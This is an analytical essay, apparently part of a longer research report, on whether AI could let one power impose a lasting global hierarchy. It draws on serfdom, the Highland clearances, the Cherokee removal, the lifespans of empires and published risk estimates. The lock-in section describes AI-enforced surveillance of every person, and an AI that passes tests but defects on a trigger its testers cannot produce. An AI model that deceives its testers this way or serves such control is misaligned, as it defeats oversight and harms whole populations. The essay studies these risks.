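The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed perhaps a third to a half of the population within a few years and left the survivors with plenty of land. On Domar's theory, serfdom should have come back in the west. In England, Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but workers and employers often ignored the law, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared. Over the next three centuries, landlords in Prussia, Poland, Bohemia and Russia tightened their control.

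Domar admitted that his theory was of little use here. He wondered whether English landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400 and by another 12% by 1450. He resorted to a political explanation. Some estates had lost far more tenants than others, and their owners were glad to take in runaways from other estates, so the landlords could not unite behind a strict law.

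Other historians put more weight on where peasants could go. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes the view of Michael Postan and of Douglass North and Robert Thomas that empty farms and town workshops gave western peasants better choices. But Robert Brenner, as Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) notes, denied that the balance of land and labour affected serfdom at all.

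Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model can explain both the decline of serfdom in western Europe after the plague and its hardening in the east. Because the model allows either outcome, it predicts little unless someone measures the peasants' alternatives independently. Comparing the two regions also doesn't isolate the plague's effect, since serfdom in the east hardened mostly a century or more later, when Polish landlords were exporting grain and the Russian state was fighting wars that threatened its survival.

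Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie, whose work the VoxEU column presents, avoided some of these problems by comparing villages within one country. They used data from 1757 on 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. All the villages had serfs, and their lords had similar legal powers, so differences in national politics could not explain the results. Lords demanded more forced labour where there was more land per person. The effect was much stronger when they also counted work with the serfs' draught animals, and it weakened as land became more plentiful.

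Domar was therefore right about Bohemia, where the lords already had the power to coerce. The Czech word for the labour they demanded was *robota*, the source of the English word "robot".

### What happens when machines do the work

If robots can do a serf's work for less than it costs to keep him alive, a landlord no longer gains by forcing him to work. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the robots lower P, the price of what the serf produces, so the landlord no longer wants his effort and stops paying for guards.

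Robots would have to be very cheap to make forced labour unprofitable, though. Suppose they cost $1 an hour, about what Forethought thinks mass production might achieve. A forced labourer who worked 3,000 hours a year would do work worth $3,000. Feeding and housing him at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day would cost about $1,100, leaving $1,900 for guards and profit. If robots cost 30 cents an hour, his work would be worth only $900, and keeping him would lose money even without guards. AI surveillance would also make guarding cheaper, so forced labour might stay profitable for some time after robots became common.

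Automation can even make coercion more profitable for a while. Domar cites Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine from the 1790s that separated cotton fibres from seeds. It removed the slowest step in producing cotton, but people still had to plant and pick it, and slavery became more profitable. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.

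AI could do the same to whatever jobs are left. If it automates everything except, say, repairing power lines in bad weather, the people who can do that will be extremely valuable. In a free country they would get rich, but a ruler with cheap surveillance and armed machines might find it cheaper to stop them from leaving than to pay them that much.

Once people's work is worth less than their upkeep, a ruler has no economic reason to keep them where they are, but he may want the land, energy and minerals there. He would then use force to keep people away from those resources.

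| | Force to extract labour | Force to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| What the ruler wants | Work or tribute | Land, energy, minerals or safety |
| What people have to do | Stay and obey detailed orders | Keep out |
| If people escape | The ruler loses income | The ruler loses nothing |
| If people die | The ruler loses a worker | The ruler loses little |
| Example | Serfdom in Russia | Removal of the Cherokee |

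In Carneiro's account of Peru, victors sometimes let the losers keep their land because living subjects could pay tribute. If subjects had no tribute worth collecting, a ruler could only kill them, drive them out or ignore them. He might well ignore people on land he had no use for, which would be the best of the three outcomes for them.

How often he would want their land depends on how much land the machines need. A hectare of wheat produces a crop worth roughly $1,000 a year. In a sunny place, a hectare of solar panels can produce electricity worth perhaps $30,000 a year, although the panels cost a lot to install. Solar power doesn't threaten farming today, because the world can get all it wants from a small part of its land, much of it desert. But if an automated economy kept doubling, its owners would eventually want better land too, and could easily outbid the people who depend on it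 for food.

### Landlords who stopped needing their tenants

The Scottish Highlands are a good test of this because the same class of landlords went from keeping people in to pushing them out. In the late 18th century many of them made money from kelp, seaweed that their tenants burned to make an alkali for soap and glass. War cut off foreign supplies, and by about 1810 kelp sold for around £20 a ton. Landlords moved tenants onto coastal plots too small to live from, so that they had to work making kelp. When many tenants preferred to emigrate, landlords lobbied for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803. Parliament presented the act as a safety measure, but it more than doubled the fare to North America.

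Cheap imports returned after the war, and by the 1830s kelp sold for less than £5 a ton. Thousands of tenants now couldn't pay their rent, and some landlords began to pay for the emigration they had earlier tried to stop. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny shipped more than 1,500 people from his Hebridean islands to Canada. Witnesses said his men hunted down and tied up some who refused to board.

Between about 1807 and 1821, the owners of the Sutherland estate evicted thousands of tenants from its inland valleys to make room for large sheep farms, which paid much higher rents. The owners' agents burned roof timbers so that families couldn't move back in, and the estate called in soldiers when tenants resisted.

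This is what the argument about exclusion predicts, and the order of events on the kelp coasts is especially hard to explain without it. But the evidence comes from only one region, and other things were happening there at the same time. Many landlords were deep in debt, the population had grown quickly, and from 1846 potato blight destroyed the main food of the poor.

The removal of the Cherokee from the south-eastern United States involved much more force. In 1838 the army used about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen to round up some 16,000 people and send them west, and perhaps 4,000 died. White settlers wanted the land, partly for cotton, but they didn't want Cherokee labour because they used enslaved Africans. Settlers in the same state, growing the same crop, therefore used force both to expel the Cherokee and to stop enslaved Africans from leaving.

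This is a reason to doubt that a continuing need for some human labour would protect humanity in general. A ruler who still needed a few million technicians would have a reason to look after them, or to lock them in, but no reason to care about anyone else.

The Cherokee case also shows that exclusion can require many enforcers at the start. There was one soldier for every two or three Cherokee, a far higher ratio than the Stasi ever had. But the round-up lasted months instead of decades, and afterwards the settlers held the land by living there. A ruler with machines could hold land by putting solar panels and drones on it instead of settlers.

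### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Highlanders could go to Glasgow or Canada, and the army sent the Cherokee to land that white settlers didn't yet want. A worldwide hierarchy would have no other country to send people to. Its rulers would have to leave them somewhere on Earth, feed them or kill them. The cases in this section are little help in predicting which they would choose, because landlords and settlers could nearly always leave others to deal with the people they evicted.

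People today are also easier to starve than medieval peasants were. A serf who ran away knew how to grow food, and an Amazonian village could plant new gardens within a season. More than half of humanity now lives in towns and cities and depends on power, fuel and deliveries that a hostile government could cut off within days. But most people today have a national government with an army, which serfs did not, and a leader would face those governments before it faced their citizens.

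Peasants also gained from competition among their masters. English landlords, for example, took in each other's runaways because they needed workers. Competition among several AI powers might not help ordinary people in the same way, because rivals with enough robots would have no use for each other's runaways, except perhaps as informers or for propaganda.

Even landlords who had no use for their tenants' labour sometimes needed them as soldiers. Sutherland had supplied a famous regiment before the evictions. When the Duke of Sutherland tried to recruit soldiers there for the Crimean War in 1854, hardly anyone enlisted, and according to a local account the men told him to send his sheep. A ruler with an army of machines would not have needed them to enlist.

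## What empires show about how long such an order could last

The fifth condition is that a global hierarchy outlasts the people who set it up. Leopold's rule over the Congo lasted 23 years and serfdom in Russia lasted more than two centuries, but some researchers think AI could keep a global hierarchy going for millions of years. Empires are the closest historical match for a ranking of peoples held by force, so their lifespans give a first estimate of how long one could last.

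### How long empires have lasted

Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution. An empire's risk of ending was therefore about the same every year, however old it was, at about 1 in 220, or 0.45%.

The chance of lasting at least t years is then e^(−t/220), which gives 63% for a century and about 1% for 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, an empire would need a yearly risk of ending of about 0.07%, roughly 6.5 times lower than the risk in this formula.

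Two other curves fitted Arbesman's data better, but he preferred the exponential one because it has only one number to estimate. The choice of curve matters most for the 1,000-year figure, since very few empires have lasted that long. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires and again found that an exponential curve fitted well. Their average lifespan was 298 years, which raises the estimated chance of lasting 1,000 years to about 3.5%.

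*The vulnerability of aging states*, a study led by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University, found that age does matter at first, with the risk of ending rising over a state's first 200 years and then levelling off. The study covered 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A new order might therefore be safer in its early years than Arbesman's average suggests, but neither study found that states become safer as they grow old.

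### Why ancient empires may be a poor guide

These figures depend on what counts as the end of an empire. Ciliberti's data count the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. For a Chinese farmer, a new dynasty often meant paying taxes to a different emperor. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill notes that Confucianism, which became China's official philosophy under the Han dynasty, remained influential for about two thousand years through changes of dynasty. The order that ordinary people live under can therefore last much longer than any one ruling family.

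Ancient empires also had neighbours who could invade them, and their rulers depended on human soldiers and slow messengers. A worldwide order run by machines would have none of these weaknesses, so it might last much longer.

Faster change could instead shorten an AI empire's life. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If an empire's risk of collapse depends on how much changes rather than how much time passes, a tenfold speed-up would cut Arbesman's average lifespan for empires from 220 years to 22. Nobody has measured how much of the risk comes from change, so it isn't clear whether an AI empire would outlast Rome.

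### What brought empires to an end

| Cause | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals outside | Aztec Empire, 1521 | Spanish soldiers and a much larger number of local allies captured the capital after smallpox had weakened it |
| Revolt | Yuan dynasty, 1368 | Chinese rebels drove the Mongol rulers out of what is now Beijing |
| Succession | Alexander the Great's empire, 323 BCE | Alexander died without a capable heir, and his generals fought over his lands and divided them |
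| Division among the elite | Soviet Union, 1991 | Hardliners attempted a coup and failed, and the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus then agreed to dissolve the union |
| Cost of control | Portuguese Empire, 1974 | After 13 years of war in Africa, army officers overthrew the government in Lisbon, and the new government gave up the colonies |

Most of these cases had more than one cause. Some of the Spaniards' allies in Mexico had been paying tribute to the Aztecs, and officers tired of a costly war split Portugal's elite. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study of 324 states, says droughts and other outside shocks are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition.

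The outcome in the Soviet case depended heavily on whether leaders were willing to use force. In June 1989 the Chinese leadership crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. That November, Mikhail Gorbachev did not intervene when the Berlin Wall fell, as Daunton (2023) describes in *Markets and Marxism*. The Chinese party is still in power, while the Soviet party lost power within two years. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that nationalists and dissidents in the Soviet bloc took opportunities they probably wouldn't have had without Gorbachev's decisions.

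Ciliberti uses the number of modern countries an empire covered as a rough measure of its size. By this measure, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until they collapsed, so their size gave little warning of the end. Longer-lived empires usually shrank before they collapsed.

### How Britain lost its industrial lead

Nineteenth-century Britain is the best-known example of a country leading the world in a new technology. Factory machines shifted power towards industrialising countries, and Britain was the first. Around 1860 it had about 2% of the world's people and made about half of the world's iron.

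The British government tried to keep its industrial technology at home. Until 1824 the law forbade skilled workers to emigrate, and until 1843 it banned the export of many kinds of machinery. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States having memorized the design of the machines, and he soon ran a mill in Rhode Island. British investors later helped pay for America's railways.

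The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23% in 1880 to 14% in 1913, while the American share rose from 15% to 32%. British output kept growing, but other countries' output grew faster. In 1878 two British cousins found a way to make good steel from iron ore rich in phosphorus. Germany had plenty of that ore, and by 1913 it made more than twice as much steel as Britain.

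A leader in AI would have some advantages that Britain lacked. Someone could carry a model's weights out of the country much as Slater carried his designs, but a rival would still need the chips to run many copies. The United States also overtook Britain partly because it had more people, and with AGI a small population would matter much less. Still, Britain banned the export of both skills and machines, and technology spread anyway because too many people could profit from spreading it.

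The British Empire lasted for decades after the United States and Germany overtook British industry. It didn't reach its greatest extent until around 1920, and Britain didn't leave India until 1947. A hierarchy can evidently survive for some time after the advantage that created it is gone.

### Why no empire covered the world

Even at its largest, the British Empire ruled only about a quarter of the world's land and people. Distance was one obstacle for early empires. In 1800 a letter from London took about half a year to reach Calcutta, so governors had to decide alone and could build their own power. Distant provinces also cost more to hold and were harder to reinforce.

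Rivals were another obstacle, because they tended to unite against whoever seemed close to dominating them. Napoleon controlled most of continental Europe in 1812, but a coalition took Paris two years later.

By about 1870 the telegraph could carry a message from Britain to India in hours, but no world empire followed. After 1945 the empires broke up. The United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding to 193 now, largely because former colonies joined. Colonised peoples had rifles, national movements and foreign supporters, which made occupation more expensive than most governments would accept.

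This history weakens an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control important matters such as taxes and territory. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now have international institutions. But the number of independent states has risen over the last 80 years, and international institutions can rarely force a powerful member to do anything.

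A singleton need not be a hierarchy held by force, and Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic. He also thinks some technologies, such as cryptography, could make a strongly centralised singleton harder to establish.

### What AI could take away

A global order would have no outside rivals. Bostrom describes how other countries limit the damage when one country is badly run. They may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its people an example to follow. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. While Japan was isolated, it almost completely stopped using guns, and it rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853. A world government could give up useful technology without facing an outside power that would push it to reverse course.

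The economist Bryan Caplan thinks outside examples also undermine rulers' own beliefs. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control every part of people's lives, could take over the world and last. The worst such governments of the 20th century were short-lived. Hitler's fell after 12 years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much milder after Stalin and Mao died.

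Caplan set out his explanation on Econlib (2005), an economics website, while he was writing the chapter. A totalitarian regime can last only if each new leader is as committed as the last. Future leaders who learn about freer countries may lose faith in the system, but if the regime shuts them off, it falls dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no freer countries or rivals. One reader replied that it would also lose the foreign enemy that dictators use to justify their power.

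Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). He admits that this involves guesswork. The estimate implies that he expects such a government to be far more durable than an ancient empire. If the chance of its emerging were 25%, its chance of then lasting a thousand years would have to be 20%, compared with about 1% for an ancient empire on Arbesman's figures. His estimate doesn't apply directly to a global hierarchy, which might leave people's private lives alone as long as they obeyed on what the rulers cared about.

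Empires change rulers often. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 had a half-life of ten years. The average reign was therefore about 14 years, and at that rate an empire that lasted for the average lifespan Arbesman found would have about 15 changes of ruler. AI might reduce the number of changes by helping to slow or stop ageing, or a ruler might hand power to an AI system that doesn't age.

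An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that stopping ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. This fits Svolik's finding that insiders remove most of the dictators who are overthrown. Caplan is concerned with the exceptions, such as Stalin and Mao, who subdued the insiders and held power until they died. A ruler with an obedient robot army might do the same.

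If machines can do the work of soldiers and police, AI could also make revolt hopeless and control cheap. Divisions within the elite would be harder to remove, because even a very small ruling group can quarrel.

Suppose each of the five causes in the table accounts for a fifth of an empire's yearly risk. If AI removed all of them except division among the elite, the average lifespan would rise from 220 years to 1,100. The order would then have about a 40% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but almost no chance of lasting 10,000. The real shares are unknown, but an order could last permanently only if every ordinary cause of collapse were removed.

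### How machines could preserve a ruler's aims

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that an order could last permanently. Lock-in means that an arrangement becomes very hard to change for a very long time. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though they don't claim that anyone is likely to build one.

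Their mechanism has four parts:

1. Storing the goal. A written constitution leaves gaps that later readers fill in as they like. The founders could instead spend a long time explaining their aims to an AI system, including how to handle difficult cases, and then store that system.
2. Protecting the copy. The institution keeps many copies in different places and compares them. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at the same point, the chance that most of them are wrong there is about 1 in 100,000.
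3. Interpreting the goal. When a new question arises, the institution starts fresh copies of the stored system, tells each one about the situation in a different way and compares their answers. The copies haven't spent centuries in office, so they have had little chance to change their minds.
4. Enforcing the answer. Other AI systems do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. Supervising systems watch them, test them in simulated crises and regularly reset them to a version that has already passed the tests.

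Human institutions have never had anything like the third step. Americans still argue about what the framers of their constitution meant, and nobody can revive the framers to ask them.

The institution would also have to keep everyone else from overthrowing it. Finnveden and his coauthors consider assigning an AI with human-level abilities to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting enough computing power to roughly match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8.3 billion people around the clock would cost about $730 trillion a year, seven times today's world output. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be less than 1% of output. They cite estimates that computing prices have fallen by between six and 300 times per decade.

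They doubt that a ruler would need to go this far. It would probably be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming an organisation of comparable strength or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. They are less sure about computer security, since a single attack might do worldwide damage in a very centralised world.

All this assumes that the institution already has uncontested economic and military dominance. The argument therefore covers only what a ruler could do after meeting the second, third and fourth conditions, not whether anyone can meet them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also separates these stages, arguing that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

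### Ways a locked-in order could still fail

Any fixed design will meet conditions that its founders didn't foresee. Suppose the founders tell the machines to keep the citizens of one country on top. After three centuries of migration and marriage, it may be unclear who those citizens are, and copies of the stored AI might disagree. Finnveden and colleagues respond that the institution could settle for a safe compromise, or avoid new questions by halting research and social change. They are especially confident that a civilisation willing to stagnate could stay stable on Earth for millions of years.

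Stagnation would be a strange choice for people who gained control of the world through faster growth. It would also leave them less able to deal with problems they hadn't already solved. However, a single world power could survive many mistakes that would have destroyed a state with rivals.

Rulers would also have to decide whether to keep the power to change the machines' goals. If they keep it, the order still depends on people who can quarrel, change their minds or die. If they give it up, they can't correct their own mistakes, and a ruler may not want to obey a machine that enforces goals he set years earlier. The paper acknowledges that almost nobody might build an institution that they could never change.

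A group could find the permanent version more attractive than a single ruler would, because its members might fear each other more than they feared a fixed rule. They could design an AI system together to enforce a compromise, which would address Davidson's worry that a winning bloc would keep splitting. But they would first have to agree on the design, while each still had reason to seize everything.

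The machines might change too. An AI system has to keep learning to be useful, and its goals may be so mixed up with the rest of what it knows that learning alters them. Resetting and voting help against random changes, but much less if every copy has the same flaw, because they would all vote the same way. A disloyal system could also behave well in every test and act only on a signal the testers couldn't produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem they couldn't solve. Finnveden and colleagues would use supervision and tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings to catch this, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

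They do point out that the rulers wouldn't need to keep the most capable AI obedient. Human-level AI would be enough, even if it were slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban anything better. If the machines stopped obeying anyway, the human hierarchy would end, but the people at the bottom might then be ruled by the machines.

Distance could become a problem again if people settled far from Earth. Bostrom says a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. An order sent to the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive, far longer than a letter to Calcutta took, and settlers there could rearm before anyone on Earth knew. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests sending only settlers whose goals are also locked in, with rules agreed in advance for resolving disputes. That could work if the goals don't drift, but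 a mistake would be very hard to correct from Earth.

### A century or for good

The word "lasting" covers very different claims. On Arbesman's average, the yearly risk of collapse would have to fall by the following amounts:

| How long the order lasts | Chance at the ancient rate | Fall in yearly risk needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 63% | None |
| 1,000 years | 1% | About 6.5-fold |
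| 10,000 years | Practically zero | About 65-fold |
| 1 million years | Practically zero | About 6,500-fold |

An AI-backed order only as durable as an ordinary ancient empire would probably last a century, which would be long enough to satisfy the fifth condition in most cases. It wouldn't need any of the mechanisms described in *AGI and Lock-in* to last that long. The main reason for doubt is that faster change might also speed up collapse.

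An order that lasted a million years would be unlike anything in history. Even natural disasters matter over such a period. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. Over a million years, that adds up to a chance of more than 60%. But they think a machine civilisation would be much hardier, since it could store energy and wouldn't need crops.

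A permanent order also differs morally from a temporary one. Ord calls a permanent one an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" and counts it as an existential catastrophe, because it would take away the chance of a good future as surely as extinction would. A tyranny of a hundred years would be terrible for several generations, but later ones could still recover.

An order meant to last for decades could turn into a permanent one. Finnveden and colleagues expect that change after AGI could be so fast that rulers would have to invest heavily in stability just to stay alive and in power for a normal lifetime. Once they had set up constant monitoring of important AI systems, making the order last ten times as long might take little more effort. They could also put off deciding exactly what to lock in. Until they did, the order would depend on each new ruler wanting to keep it. Stalin's successors,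 for example, released most of the prisoners in his labour camps within a few years of his death.

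## How likely it is when the conditions are combined

All five conditions have to hold, so the claim can't be more likely than the least likely of them. A more precise estimate requires a probability for each condition and some idea of how the conditions affect one another. Researchers have published several probabilities for lasting tyranny and for disasters involving AI, but most of them are for a different event from the one considered here.

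### Published estimates

The table below lists the nearest estimates. Caplan's comes from a book chapter, and the philosopher Toby Ord's come from *The Precipice* (2020). Aird's (2020) public database of existential risk estimates also includes Ord's figures. The figures for AI researchers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and from a Hungarian news report on the newest round of the same survey, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last row gives a result from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, as reported in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

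| Who and when | Event or question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | A world totalitarian government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | "Other" human-made risks, including lasting dystopia, cause an existential catastrophe by 2120 | About 2% |
| Ord, 2020 | Unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2120 | About 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Do authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserve substantial or extreme concern? | 73% said yes |
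| AI researchers, 2023 | Does AI that worsens economic inequality deserve it? | 71% said yes |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Power centralisation causes a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective precautions | Over 10% |

Caplan's 5% estimate is for a different event from a global hierarchy held through AI. It allows any technology and gives the event a thousand years to begin, but it requires the government to be totalitarian and to last another thousand years. Spread evenly over the thousand years in which it could begin, 5% comes to about 0.5% a century. His probability is only 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, but 25% if it falls to one. Nearly all the risk he sees therefore depends on something like the third condition.

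Ord's 2% covers several unrelated dangers, including nanotechnology and hostile aliens, so his figure for dystopia alone must be lower. It isn't clear whether he would count a dystopia that people run with obedient AI in this 2% or in his 10% for AI. He says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who in 2015 estimated the chances of many global disasters, thought nobody could quantify how likely bad global governance was to end civilisation for good.

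The 73% and 71% measure how many researchers were worried, not how likely the outcomes are. Researchers might worry about an outcome because they think it likely or because it would be terrible, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that its results can't separate the two. And the question about authoritarian rulers covered control of their own populations, not of other countries.

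The 2024 figures include extinction, and it is unclear how many respondents would also count a world in which some humans rule all the others. About 10% of the people invited replied. The wording of the questions also greatly affected the answers. Researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Even if the methods are sound, people who build AI might have no special insight into what governments will do with it.

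The study of 272 experts is closest to the subject, but its definition of catastrophe is much milder than a global hierarchy held by force. It includes any losses of more than $100 billion, about 0.1% of a year's world output. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers also warn against combining the study's probabilities for different risks into one total, because the risks overlap.

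Experts don't agree about the earlier steps either. In a July 2026 survey on who will have the most advanced AI in 2035, foreign policy experts disagreed on almost everything except that governments are unprepared (Council on Foreign Relations, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes nearly the same outcome as the claim, in which a small group uses AI to subjugate the rest of the world for a long time, but gives no probability.

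Averaging these figures wouldn't help, because they measure different things and, as Aird warns, many of the people who made such estimates had seen one another's numbers. His database includes estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI that range from 0.05% to 50%. One contributor, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, said his own numbers would all be different if he were asked a second time.

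### Multiplying the conditions

The other approach is to estimate the conditions one at a time. The chance that all five hold is:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 if 1 holds) × P(3 if 1 and 2 hold) × P(4 if 1 to 3 hold) × P(5 if 1 to 4 hold)

The table shows two illustrative sets of numbers. Nobody has measured any of them.

| Condition, if the earlier ones hold | Cautious | High | What most separates the two |
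|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone controls scarce inputs | 0.3 | 0.8 | Whether rivals and allies keep chokepoints of their own |
| 2. The lead grows | 0.2 | 0.6 | Whether invention outruns copying |
| 3. The leader can compel other states | 0.2 | 0.6 | Whether nuclear retaliation stays reliable |
| 4. It can rule without people's cooperation | 0.3 | 0.7 | Whether machines can do the physical work and obey |
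| 5. The order lasts | 0.1 | 0.5 | Whether the rulers stay united |
| All five | 0.04% | 10% | |

Each high number is at most five times its cautious counterpart, but the totals differ by a factor of 280. Two people who disagree fairly mildly about each step can therefore reach very different totals.

The cautious estimate of 0.1 for the fifth condition looks too low if "lasts" only means outliving the founders. An order that collapsed at the same rate as ancient empires would have a 63% chance of surviving a century. Using 0.6 instead raises the cautious total to about 0.2%. The 0.1 makes more sense if one expects faster change to speed up collapse too, or if "lasts" means surviving for many centuries.

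### When one cause drives several conditions

The same event could make several of the conditions come true together. For example, a fast intelligence explosion would widen the leader's advantage and help the leader find submarines and build a robot police force. The most common mistake in using the formula is to enter the chance of each condition on its own, which ignores this connection.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a fast intelligence explosion has a 20% chance. Each condition has a probability of 0.8 if it happens and 0.2 if it doesn't, and nothing else links them. Each condition then has an overall chance of 32% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). Multiplying five independent chances of 32% gives 0.34%. But the true figure in this example is:

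0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 6.6%

That is about 20 times as high. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Condition | Chance on its own | Chance if all the earlier ones hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 32% | 50% |
| 3 | 32% | 68% |
| 4 | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 32% | 79% |
| All five | 0.34% | 6.6% |

Each condition that comes true makes it more likely that an explosion is under way, which makes the next condition more likely too. If the first three hold, there is a 94% chance that an explosion has happened. Without an explosion, all five would come true in only about 1 in 3,000 cases.

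Actual forecasts also vary widely with the assumed speed of AI progress. Aird's database includes AI researcher Rohin Shah's estimate of about a 10% chance that AI acting against humans causes an existential catastrophe if people concerned about the long-term future do nothing more to prevent it. His estimate rises to about 70% if AI abilities jump suddenly instead of improving gradually, though he is much less sure of that figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May–June 2026 survey that included the chance of large economies sliding into authoritarianism. For many of the survey's questions, forecasters had to assume a particular speed of AI progress, which helps show how much of the risk comes from speed.

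In the example, the total depends heavily on the chance of an intelligence explosion. Lowering that chance from 20% to 5% cuts the total from 6.6% to 1.7%, and raising it to 50% increases the total to about 16%. The total also falls to 1.7% if the chance stays at 20% but an explosion would not weaken nuclear deterrence, so that the probability of the third condition is 0.2 with or without one. A submarine fleet that stayed hidden through an intelligence explosion would therefore reduce the risk as much as lowering the chance of an explosion to 5%.

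Dependence between the conditions can also lower the combined probability. An obviously growing lead gives other countries a reason to build more missiles, form alliances or sabotage data centres, so meeting the second condition could make the third less likely.

### Adding up the routes

Counting only one route makes the total too low. Even if an American-led bloc would probably fall apart, China might still succeed, or a small group that had taken over either the bloc or China. If the chances were, for illustration, 1% for the bloc, 0.5% for China and 0.5% for a small group, the total would be 2%. The chances can be added as long as each possible future is counted under only one route, so a coup inside the bloc should count as the small group's success rather than the bloc's.

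The five numbers should also differ between routes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues against multiplying the same factors for every kind of AI catastrophe, because their importance depends on how the catastrophe happens. For example, a small group should get a lower number than a large bloc for the fourth condition, because it has fewer willing people. 80,000 Hours reports that experts disagree about whether power grabs, great wealth or control of information matters most, which is another reason not to base the estimate on only one of them.

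The opposite mistake is to keep thinking up routes to this outcome and add a percentage point for each, so that the total depends mostly on how many routes someone lists.

### Who disputes which condition

People who disagree about the combined likelihood often disagree mainly about one or two conditions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the second condition most directly. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet and to take decades to have its full effect. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to use those products. The last step depends on how fast people and organisations change. American factories took around 40 years to get large gains from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work to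 suit the new motors.

Slow adoption would give other countries time to copy, arm and organise. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect much future work to be supervising AI, which would leave a ruler dependent on the supervisors and make the fourth condition less likely. But they list concentration of power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology, so their view is a poor reason to ignore milder forms of the problem.

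Their argument is strong for hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and rules change slowly. It is weaker for AI research, which Anthropic says its systems are already automating quickly. Slow adoption would also hold back the leader's rivals, so it doesn't by itself determine who ends up ahead. It mainly makes a sudden break less likely. If the chance of a fast explosion in the earlier example were 2%, the total would be about 0.7%.

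Many economists doubt the second condition for a different reason: they expect little extra growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He assumed that in that time AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of the economy's work and cut the cost of that work by around 14%. His estimate concerned AI that resembled the systems of the early 2020s. Today's systems are far more capable, and the estimate is of very little use for predicting the effects of machines that could do nearly everything.

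Bottlenecks are a better reason to expect limited growth even from very capable AI. If AI did 80% of all work for free but people still had to do the other 20%, moving everyone to the remaining work could raise output at most fivefold. A country that became five times as rich would be formidable, but its lead would fall far short of the 100-fold gap that Sytsma used to mark extreme dominance.

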